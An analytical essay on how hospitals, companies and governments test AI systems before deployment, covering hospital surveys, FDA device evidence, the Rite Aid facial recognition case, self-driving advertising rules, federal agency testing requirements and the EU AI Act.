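A hospital may buy a general-purpose AI assistant that can draft letters, explain lab results, write software and answer almost any question. The vendor could reasonably argue that nobody can validate thousands of uses.

Most uses carry little risk, so the hospital does not need to validate them all. For example, a manager who asks for a draft meeting invitation will read it before sending it. The hospital can concentrate on safety-relevant uses, such as summarizing a patient's record for the night doctor, and tell staff not to use the assistant for other safety-relevant tasks until someone has tested them. Epoch similarly tested particular tasks and started automating the one that a model did well enough.

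Testing important uses is also more valuable when systems are this broad, because success at one task doesn't reliably predict success at another. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) described Claude Fable 5.2 as often performing at an expert's level but falling well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He added that these gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

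The objection is harder to answer for uses nobody planned, such as a nurse asking the assistant about a drug dose despite the rules. The hospital could review a random sample of 100 conversations each month. If 5 percent of all conversations concern drug doses, the chance that none appears in the sample is less than 1 percent. But a dangerous use that occurs once in 10,000 conversations could go unnoticed for years, so the hospital would have to accept that risk or restrict what the assistant can do.

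### Comparing software with people

Hospitals can also demand too much of software. Nurses and doctors miss sepsis too, so a hospital that rejects software for missing 40 percent of cases may be keeping a process that misses more. The relevant test is whether patients do better with the software than they do now.

That comparison still requires a test, since few hospitals know how often their staff miss sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared when the second version of Epic's software flagged sepsis with when clinicians first showed that they suspected it, such as by ordering antibiotics. When the software was right, it was ahead of the staff by a median that ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. The study did not measure whether patients were treated sooner or lived longer as a result.

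The Remote Labor Index also measures AI against people, with human judges comparing each AI result to a paid professional's work on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional in 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best system when the test began, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A company could use such a result to decide which projects to give to AI, but it would be unfair to demand perfection from AI when clients often accept imperfect work from people.

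Software can have a higher average detection rate than people and still miss cases they would catch. If software catches 60 percent of sepsis cases and nurses catch 50 percent, the software may still miss patients whom any nurse would notice, such as a confused and shivering man whose blood results are late. Before replacing the nurses' checks with software, the hospital needs to know which patients each would miss and whether it can afford to keep both.

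Testing can also harm patients. During a silent trial, the software may correctly identify someone with sepsis while nobody on the ward sees the warning. The hospital can limit this harm by deciding in advance how long the trial will last and what result would justify switching on the alerts early. In MetroHealth's trial, the patients treated without alerts waited a median of 42 minutes longer for antibiotics, though nobody knew beforehand that the alerts would help.

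## What evidence deployers gather

In a national survey, most US hospitals that use predictive AI said they had tested at least some of it on their own patients' data. The survey does not show how well they tested it or what they found.

### What hospitals say they test

The American Hospital Association, a trade group, surveys hospitals about their information technology each year. In 2023, it began asking what share of their predictive models had been evaluated with data from their own hospital or health system. The choices were all, most, some, few, none and "don't know." Hospitals answered separately for accuracy and for bias, such as a higher false alarm rate among patients of one race. Predictive models include older statistical formulas as well as machine learning, so a simple sepsis score counts.

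In January 2025, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published an analysis of the first answers in *Health Affairs*. The sample included 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Healthcare Dive reported that 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models, and that 61 percent of those tested them locally for accuracy and 44 percent for bias.

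A September 2025 brief from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, shows that some of the other 39 percent had also tested models for accuracy. In the same 2023 survey, 80 percent of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy, and 63 percent had tested all or most. Nong's figures are close to 63 percent, so they probably describe hospitals that test most of their models.

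ONC also reported the 2024 answers:

| What the hospital checked | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Some or a few, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Performance after launch | Not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

At most about 3 to 5 percent of hospitals answered "none" to any of these questions in 2024, and many more didn't know. The chief information officer usually answered, and if that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the sepsis alerts, the nurses probably don't either.

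About half of hospitals responded to the survey in 2024. ONC weighted the answers to match the country's hospitals by size, ownership and other traits, but this cannot correct the results if hospitals that test their AI were more likely to respond. The question also does not define "evaluation," so a hospital that checked 20 old records and one that ran a six-month silent trial could both answer "all models." The survey did not require hospitals to report whether they tested before launch, what they found or whether they changed anything.

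The words "or health system" also let a hospital count an evaluation of its whole system as local. Suppose a chain of 12 hospitals tests its sepsis software on pooled records, with the same number of cases from each hospital. The software catches 65 percent of cases at 11 hospitals and 30 percent at the twelfth, a rural hospital where laboratory results arrive late. The pooled rate is 62 percent, well above a 50 percent threshold. All 12 hospitals can truthfully report a local evaluation, even though the software falls below the threshold at the rural one.

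### Which hospitals test

Hospitals with more resources test more of their predictive AI models, and they accounted for nearly all the increase in testing between 2023 and 2024. The table shows ONC data on what share of the hospitals using predictive AI tested all or most of their models for accuracy.

| Type of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% |
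| Independent | 44% | 41% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% |
| Uses the leading records vendor | 69% | 80% |
| Uses another records vendor | 53% | 52% |

Independent hospitals are also much less likely to use predictive AI. In 2024, 37 percent of them used it, compared with 86 percent of hospitals in systems. Multiplying these shares by the share of users in each group that did not report testing most of their models shows that the two groups are nearly equal overall. About 22 percent of all independent hospitals and 21 percent of all system hospitals used predictive AI without reporting that they had tested most of their models.

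For-profit hospitals reported the most testing. Oddly, the share that said they had tested all or most models was the same for accuracy and bias, at 85 percent in 2023 and 83 percent in 2024. Among nonprofit hospitals, the two figures differed by 17 points or more. A few large for-profit chains may have given one answer for all their hospitals, in which case the survey contains fewer independent reports than its sample size suggests.

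Nong and colleagues also found more local testing at hospitals that built their own models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* contrasted them with hospitals that used an algorithm from their records vendor. A team that builds a model has to measure its accuracy during development, so it already has the data and skills for local testing. A hospital that buys a model can switch it on without having either. In 2024, 80 percent of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of their models from their records vendor.

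### Generative AI arrived after the testing figures

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5 percent of hospitals had generative AI built into their records systems in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) put the figure at 61 percent a year later, or 77 percent including separate tools. The 2026 article describes this as more than double the earlier rate, but the rate for built-in tools slightly less than doubled.

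The most common use of AI, at 73 percent of hospitals, was listening to visits and drafting the doctor's notes. A third of hospitals used it to summarize a patient's chart when one nurse hands over to another, and an omission in that summary could injure the patient. The 2026 article covers which tools hospitals use and who made them, but not whether anyone tested them, so the 2024 figures on predictive models are still the best guide to hospitals' testing habits.

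Everson and colleagues used those figures to ask whether careful hospitals adopted generative AI first. They counted how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) each hospital ran on most or all of its predictive models. About 47 percent ran all three and 33 percent ran none.

| Checks run on most or all predictive models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
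|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The hospitals that ran all three checks were as interested in generative AI as those that ran one or two, but more of them were still waiting to adopt it. They may have been testing it first, although the survey did not cover this. The hospitals that ran no checks were the slowest to adopt it, but they still made up about 23 percent of the hospitals using both predictive models and generative AI in 2024.

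### Naming a committee is not testing

In the 2024 survey, 97 percent of hospitals with predictive AI could name someone accountable for evaluating it, and 66 percent had a special committee or task force. Only 71 percent had tested most of their models for accuracy. So at least 26 percent had someone accountable for evaluation but did not report testing most of their models for accuracy.

Other survey questions about governance also don't measure how often AI makes mistakes. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a 2026 article on software that clinicians create with AI, cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders. Only 22 percent were confident that they could produce a complete audit trail for their AI within 30 days, and 29 percent enforced policies for keeping an inventory of it. Both are useful. An audit trail helps a hospital find out why the software missed a particular patient, but the hospital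 still has to count the missed patients to learn how often that happens.

In the same survey, 70 percent reported at least one failed AI pilot. Pilots are meant to test whether software works, so a pilot that ends because the software did not work has served its purpose.

### What comes with an authorized device

A hospital that lacks the staff to test an AI medical device, such as software that reads scans, might rely on review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must authorize these devices before sale. Nearly all reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not have to test it on new patients first.

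The evidence becomes scarcer as the standard rises. The first row of this table comes from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. The other rows come from *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), which examined all the AI devices authorized by December 5, 2025.

| Public evidence | Share of authorized AI devices |
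|---|---|
| Any clinical performance study, usually on past cases | About half |
| A trial in the public registry | 34 of 1,357 (2.5%) |
| A registered trial with a journal article | 12 of 1,357 (0.9%) |
| A trial that measured how patients fared | 3 of 1,357 (0.2%) |

Manufacturers of another quarter of the devices stated that they had done no clinical performance study. Of the 34 registered trials, 28 measured accuracy or another proxy for patients' health, and industry sponsored 32.

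The title of the 2026 article overstates its evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed a trial that a university hospital ran later. Their automated search of medical journals depended on product names. Many devices also do not need a trial that counts deaths. If software measures the volume of a heart chamber on a scan, a hospital mainly needs to know whether the measurement is right. The shortage of trials matters more for software that changes whom a doctor treats.

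### Do untested devices fail more often?

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 950 devices and found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for those with no reported clinical validation. We would expect such a link if testing before sale prevents failures. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, some more than once, and 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

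In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8 percent of those without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. Most of this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one. The uncertainty around each estimate was several times larger than the gap between them.

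The adjustment for hardware may explain much of the change. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1 percent of products that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1 percent of standalone software. Equipment can overheat or break whether or not anyone tested the AI. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the year and the medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware.

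Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. They suggest that investor pressure may lead such companies to launch too early, which would fit deployment driven by signaling. A simpler explanation is that public companies sell more units, so more customers can notice a fault.

Recalls are a poor measure of AI errors because somebody has to notice the error first. A scanner that misses one tumor in ten may never be recalled if no hospital checks its results. The link between missing evidence and later failure is plausible, but these studies don't establish it.

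### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The FTC (2023) alleged in a complaint that the company never tested the system's accuracy before launch, during its pilot or afterward. Rite Aid settled but disagreed with the allegations, Zboraj reported in *Rite Aid Banned From Using Facial Recognition as Part of FTC Settlement*. The following account is the FTC's.

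Rite Aid built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, often from blurry camera images, and told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible." Software compared camera images of every customer with the list. When it found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones, usually with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave. The alerts generally left out the software's confidence score.

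A long watchlist produces many false alarms even when the software is very accurate. Suppose it wrongly matches two different faces only once in a million comparisons, and the list has 20,000 people on it. The chance that an innocent customer triggers an alert is then:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

A store with 500 customers a day would get about ten false alerts a day and confront ten innocent people as a result. If the software also recognizes one customer a day who is on the list, one alert in 11 is right. A vendor could still describe this software as 99.9999 percent accurate.

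The contract with Rite Aid's first vendor disclaimed any promise about accuracy and any responsibility for misidentifying people. Rite Aid did not ask whether the vendor had tested the system. It tried the system in a few stores before expanding it but did not count the false alerts there. When it changed vendors, it again neither sought nor received any test results.

The company could have found the problem with little effort by comparing the times and places of alerts it already had on record. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the software generated more than 2,000 alerts for people it had also reported in a distant city so recently that they could hardly have made the trip. An image that employees uploaded in the Bronx produced over 1,000 alerts in about two months, more than 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles.

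Employees were supposed to record the outcome of each alert but didn't for about two-thirds of them. They acted on many false alerts. In one store, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another, they called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to an image that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair." An internal presentation that argued for expanding the program listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance."

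### What the FTC required

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's use of the camera system without reasonable precautions was an unfair practice, a charge that did not depend on a false claim about the cameras. People suffered humiliation, searches and expulsion from shops where they bought medicine. They could hardly have avoided the system, because Rite Aid did not tell customers about it and told employees not to reveal it. The FTC judged that the benefits did not outweigh these harms.

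The Rite Aid case therefore addressed deployment without evidence, which laws against deception usually don't cover. But it does not establish that every untested deployment is unfair. The missing tests were one of several alleged failures, along with poor images, untrained staff and a lack of attention to race and sex. No court ruled on whether the lack of testing alone would have been unfair. A hospital with untested sepsis alerts could also argue that its patients benefit overall, which Rite Aid's innocent customers plainly did not.

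The order bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years but carries no fine, according to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023). Rite Aid must delete the images it collected and any models or algorithms built from them. If it later uses a similar system, it must run a monitoring program. The program includes written assessments, testing, staff training and an evaluation of each system, according to Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid Over Facial Recognition*. It has to address harms such as severe distress and any greater effect on people of a particular race, sex, age or disability. It must also provide for keeping a system out of the stores or removing it.

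Rite Aid would have to test a new system even if it made no public claims about it, whereas the FTC's order against Workado, which sells an AI text detector, requires evidence only when the company makes a claim.

### Pilots, schools and other companies

Rite Aid's internal practices are public because the FTC investigated them. A shop that tested its cameras carefully would be unlikely to appear in a complaint, so the case cannot show how often shops test theirs, let alone how often schools or police forces do.

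A pilot does not necessarily test whether a product works. A school's trial of Evolv's weapons scanners, for example, is useful evidence only if the school decides beforehand which errors to count and how to find them.

General company surveys are hard to compare with the hospital survey because they tend to cover different topics. The chief AI officers who told IBM that they start projects even when they cannot assess the impact may have meant the impact on profit. A company can know how much money a chatbot saves without knowing how often it gives customers wrong answers.

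### Why deployers test so little

Testing AI models takes skilled people. According to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, Stanford's hospital system spent 115 hours of work over eight to ten months auditing two models for fairness and reliability, or about 58 hours per model. The average hospital with AI reported about nine uses for it in 2025. If each use needed one such audit, the audits would take about 540 hours, or a little over a quarter of one employee's year.

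A large hospital can spare the hours, but ten months is a long wait for an audit of software that its vendor keeps updating. A rural hospital with 20 beds may have nobody who can do the work. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, an October 2026 review, concluded that most hospitals lack the infrastructure and trained staff to govern AI properly.

Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he did not believe that a single US health system could validate an AI algorithm used in patient care. This is hard to reconcile with the survey in which 71 percent of hospitals said they had tested most of their models. The University of Michigan's published tests of Epic's sepsis alerts are a clear counterexample if he meant testing accuracy. He was closer to the truth if he meant continuously checking whether patients do better, since few hospitals could do that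 for every product. Many of the evaluations hospitals reported in the survey are probably much simpler than that.

Some errors are also hard to count because nobody learns the right answer. At the University of Pennsylvania's health system, an algorithm predicts which cancer patients are likely to die soon, to remind doctors to discuss the patients' wishes with them. Hospitals record deaths, so the health system can compare the predictions with what happened. Rite Aid had no similar record. Employees who asked a stranger to leave seldom found out who the stranger was, and shoplifters whom the cameras missed didn't trigger an alert.

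To evaluate generative AI, someone has to decide what a good answer looks like. Stanford researchers compared AI summaries of patients' histories with what a doctor would write and found an error rate of 35 percent even in the best case. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, told a reporter that no standard existed for comparing the output of AI note-taking tools. Without one, two hospitals could test the same product and report very different error rates.

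Buyers tend to assume that the seller has tested the product. Rite Aid's vendors disclaimed their products' accuracy, and some alerts said that the entire risk was "with you." That left the checking to Rite Aid, which passed it to shop employees with at most an hour or two of training. Hospitals that ask vendors about testing may not get an answer. The abstracts of the *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference* include a project with Minnesota health system leaders that identified vendor transparency as a significant challenge.

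Sellers have little financial reason to volunteer the evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value a medical AI start-up by milestones such as FDA clearance, and that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not patients do better with them. A trial is expensive, and its result might be bad. The hospital chain faced the same calculation with its announcement to investors, which played the role that clearance plays here.

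Cancer care staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* described validation as laborious and questioned why they had to repeat it for the same tool in different cities of one region. They also acknowledged that it is hard to know how large an area counts as "local". Their objection is reasonable if the hospitals use the same scanners, see similar patients and work in the same way. A short check of what differs at each site would avoid most of the repetition. The chain with the slow rural laboratory, for example, could run its full test once and then check only the timing of alerts at each hospital.

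### When a test changed the decision

Hospitals that test AI systems learn things they need to know. Researchers at Yale compared six systems that warn staff when a patient is deteriorating and found large differences in performance. A hospital choosing from brochures could easily have picked one of the worst. The comparison took several days on a supercomputer, which is more computing power than most buyers have, but other hospitals can use the results as a starting point once they are published.

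A routine check at Pennsylvania showed that the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study, said it had failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to have the conversation, and that some patients may have had unnecessary chemotherapy as a result. He also said that many institutions do not routinely monitor their products.

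Published examples of hospitals that tested a product and then refused to buy it are harder to find. A hospital gains little by publishing such a result, and it may still depend on the vendor for other software. The missing cases probably make testing look less useful than it is.

Developers who test their own models have more reason to publish, because they can report how they fixed the problems they find. *The silent trial* describes a medical model that had an AUROC of 0.90 on past cases. Before clinicians used the model to make decisions, the team ran it silently on live data, where its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. The team looked for sources of bias and for differences between the old and new data, and added other clinical information. The revised model scored 0.85 on the data from the first silent trial and 0.91 in a second one.

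## Rules that already link AI claims or use to tested performance

Most deployers decide for themselves whether to test an AI system. A few rules limit that choice by requiring evidence before a product name or a system can be used. Very few of these rules set a standard the system has to meet, and the ones with the largest penalties had not taken effect by December 2026.

### Reserved names for cars in Great Britain

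From January 7, 2027, a carmaker may not advertise a car in Great Britain as "self-driving" unless the government has authorized it as a vehicle that can drive itself. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) created this offense but let ministers choose which words to restrict. According to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), ministers chose eight terms, including "driverless," "autonomous driving" and "drive itself." The words "automated" and "autonomous" on their own are restricted only when they describe the whole vehicle, so a carmaker can still advertise "autonomous emergency braking."

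The UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) set the aim that authorized vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers." That standard is higher than average human driving, since the average includes people who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones. The government decides whether a vehicle is safe enough to authorize, so a carmaker cannot declare its own vehicle authorized.

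A carmaker that avoids the listed words by using one such as "robotaxi" could still commit a second offense, which covers any advertising likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorized vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally. For this purpose, the Act treats an unauthorized vehicle as unable to do so, so a company could not argue that its advertisement was true by showing that its cars had driven a million miles without a crash. The FTC's substantiation rule is more lenient because it lets a company rely on its own tests if they are good enough.

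Either offense can lead to a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. A director also commits the offense if it happened with their consent or through their neglect. The transport secretary can ask a court for an injunction. Morgan Lewis notes that the UK's competition regulator can act against misleading car advertisements under a separate consumer law, without going to court first. The regulator's penalties can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

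The rule on reserved names should be easy to enforce, since an official only has to find the name in an advertisement and check whether the government has authorized the car. But a carmaker with a safe vehicle must keep quiet about it while waiting for a decision, and a buyer learns only that a car passed, not which of two authorized cars is safer.

### Tesla's names in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had no such list when it acted against Tesla, so it had to show that the company's wording was misleading. From May 2021, Tesla advertised driver-assistance features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability." Its website said the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat." According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), cars with these features could not operate as autonomous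 vehicles then or in December 2025.

The California DMV filed its accusations in November 2023. Two years later, an administrative law judge found the terms misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot." The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reported in February that Tesla would keep both licenses because it had stopped using the term in California marketing, almost five years after the advertisements began.

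Tesla has also sued to overturn the ruling, saying the DMV unfairly portrayed it as a fraud (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, 2026).

Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)," and the DMV accepted that. The British regulations would probably not allow that name for an unauthorized car, because "self-driving" is on the list whatever words follow it. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla has started calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in the European Union. Dutch regulators had approved a more restricted version of the system in April 2026 while stating that a car equipped with it "is not self-driving."

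Tesla's customers have found it harder than the DMV to challenge the same kind of claim. California buyers sued over Tesla's website statement that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class because they could not show that every buyer had been exposed to the statement (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and Tesla denies the allegations. British prosecutors will not have to prove exposure, since it is enough that the company could reasonably expect a driver to come across the term.

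The dispute in California was about what drivers would think the car could do. The DMV did not require Tesla to publish how often drivers have to take over, and the new name did not change the car's capabilities. A more accurate name may still prevent crashes if it leads drivers to keep watching the road.

### AI in US federal agencies

US federal agencies have to test some AI systems before using them, regardless of what the agencies say publicly about those systems. The requirement comes from M-25-21, an April 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It applies to "high-impact" AI, which OMB defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Having a person check the output does not by itself exempt a system.

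For high-impact AI, an agency must run tests that simulate the outcomes it expects in the real world, assess the system's likely impact and monitor it in use, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Under the memo, AI is presumed to be high-impact if it affects a patient's diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment, so sepsis alerts in a Veterans Affairs hospital would almost certainly qualify.

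The memo sets no minimum accuracy for a system. An agency could find that its sepsis alerts catch 40 percent of cases, record the result and turn the alerts on, provided an official accepts the risk after an independent review.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following these practices. An agency that is not following them for a particular use must "safely discontinue" the AI. That is a stronger remedy than most in this field, but the agency applies it to itself. Its chief AI officer is in charge of compliance and is also responsible for promoting the use of AI. OMB can ask for the records, but the memo does not provide for fines.

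The published inventories give some idea of how much AI the rule covers. Agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026). Government Executive (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses, about 12 percent of the total. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the high-impact uses, including software that summarizes clinical data and a voice bot for its call center.

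Veterans Affairs may have reached its total because it runs hospitals, or because it applied the definition more strictly than other agencies did. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration listed no high-impact uses. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* had already found that agencies' compliance plans varied widely in their approach to such uses.

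After the deadline passed, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Wilkinson, in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reported that some had met the requirements, a few appeared to have missed the deadline, and others had reclassified their systems. FedScoop found, for example, that the Department of Energy had changed two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the testing requirements.

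Reclassification can be correct, as with an assistant that drafts emails. It is not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's safety, and testing it as if it were would waste time that the laboratory could spend on riskier systems. But reclassifying a system is much cheaper than testing it, and the agency that decides is the one that saves the money. Outsiders could judge these decisions better if the inventory explained each one.

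An agency can avoid the requirements in two other ways. The first is to run a pilot, which is exempt if it is limited in size and length and the chief AI officer certifies it. This exemption is reasonable because an agency often needs a pilot to find out how a system performs, but patients in a pilot can be injured too. The memo asks agencies to let people opt in or out when possible. The second is to grant a waiver, which excuses a particular use from one or more of the practices. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report their waivers, and agencies must also disclose them publicly, so a waiver is at least easier to notice than a system that nobody classified as high-impact.

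### Banks and their models

In 2011, bank regulators issued guidance telling banks to validate their models, including those they bought. People who had not built a model were supposed to check its reasoning and compare its predictions with what happened. A bank therefore had a clearer duty to test a purchased credit-scoring model than a hospital had to test purchased sepsis alerts.

The three main federal bank regulators replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new version still describes how to manage the risk that a model is wrong, but it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also has little force. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators,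 as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism."

Generative and agentic AI are also "not within the scope" of the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving," according to the text quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). A bank that scores loan applicants with an older kind of machine learning should still look to the guidance, but a bank that has a generative model read each application and recommend a decision has to work out for itself how to test that model. According to Protiviti, a consulting firm, the regulators have promised to ask for information about AI models, which could lead to new guidance.

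The exclusion is defensible because methods designed for a formula with 20 inputs don't transfer easily to a model that produces open-ended text, and a badly designed test could give a bank false confidence. But the difficulty of testing a system is also a reason to be careful about relying on it, and the guidance now has the least detail on the systems that banks find hardest to understand.

Banks have their own reasons to validate some models, since a bank that lends to people who can't repay loses money and finds out within a few years. It is much less likely to discover that its model led it to turn away people who would have repaid, because it never lent to them. The weaker guidance therefore matters more for refused applicants than for the bank's losses.

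### What European deployers will learn

The European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to tell deployers how accurate those systems are. The high-risk category includes many uses of AI in employment, education and access to essential services, as well as AI in some regulated products. Four of the Act's articles relate to testing.

| Article | Who must act | What the article requires |
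|---|---|---|
| 15 | Provider | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions |
| 13 | Provider | Explain the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could affect it |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works |
| 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before first use |

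The rural hospital with the slow laboratory would benefit most from Article 13. If the vendor knows that its alerts arrive too late when blood results are delayed, it would have to say so in the instructions, and the hospital could check whether its laboratory is fast enough before buying. However, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a number, and generally leaves the provider to justify the level it chooses. For many systems that are not part of a regulated product, the provider must also put the instructions in a public database, where other buyers could compare them.

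The deployer's duties are lighter. Under Article 26, a hospital would have to monitor the alerts and suspend them if it had reason to think they were dangerous, but it would not have to measure their accuracy on its own patients before using them. The rights assessment required by Article 27 covers who could be harmed and what the deployer will do about it, but a deployer could complete it thoughtfully without knowing how often the system is wrong.

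National authorities will enforce these duties. A provider or deployer that breaks its main obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

None of these duties applied in December 2026. They were due to begin for many high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but an EU regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. If the alerts counted as part of a regulated medical device, the later date would apply. Until then, the hospital can ask the vendor for the same information in its contract.

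### Model cards for US hospital software

A 2023 federal rule already gives US hospitals a right to some of this information. Developers of certified health records software must describe the predictive tools they supply with it. The description, often called a model card, covers, for example, the data used to build the tool, how it was tested outside the place where it was developed (external validation), and what the tests showed. If the developer has no information about outside testing, the software must indicate that, which is a useful warning for hospitals.

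The rule applies to developers of certified software, which supports care at more than 96 percent of hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. A developer that ignores the rule risks losing its certification, which its customers need to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. But the rule leaves a large gap because it covers only tools that a developer supplies as part of certified software, so a separate company that sells sepsis alerts directly to a hospital can stay outside it. The descriptions go to selected users at the hospital, and patients usually don't see them.

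On December 29, 2025, the office that wrote the rule proposed removing the model cards. It took comments until February 27, 2026 (ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025)), and still described the change as a proposal in August 2026.

According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the office gave two reasons: the White House's policy of deregulating AI and a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Model cards may have benefited few patients directly, since a busy nurse won't open one before responding to an alert, but they can help a purchasing committee compare two products or a hospital set its alert threshold. A study that looked only at how often clinicians opened the cards would miss these uses. A better study would examine whether hospitals that read the cards bought different software or tested it more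 carefully.

If the proposal becomes final, hospitals can still ask vendors for test results, and large hospital systems will probably get them. Independent rural hospitals have less bargaining power and would lose more.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies try AI that would otherwise break the rules on who may practice medicine, under agreements that reduce human supervision in stages. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the office cannot approve such an agreement unless the head of the agency that regulates the profession also signs it.

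On October 5, 2026, a pilot began in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

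The 3/*n* rule that applied to Pieces' patient summaries also shows what we can conclude from these numbers. The table includes 250 cases because an earlier Utah pilot used that number.

| Cases reviewed with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of this result if the AI errs once in 100 cases | Chance if it errs once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 90% |
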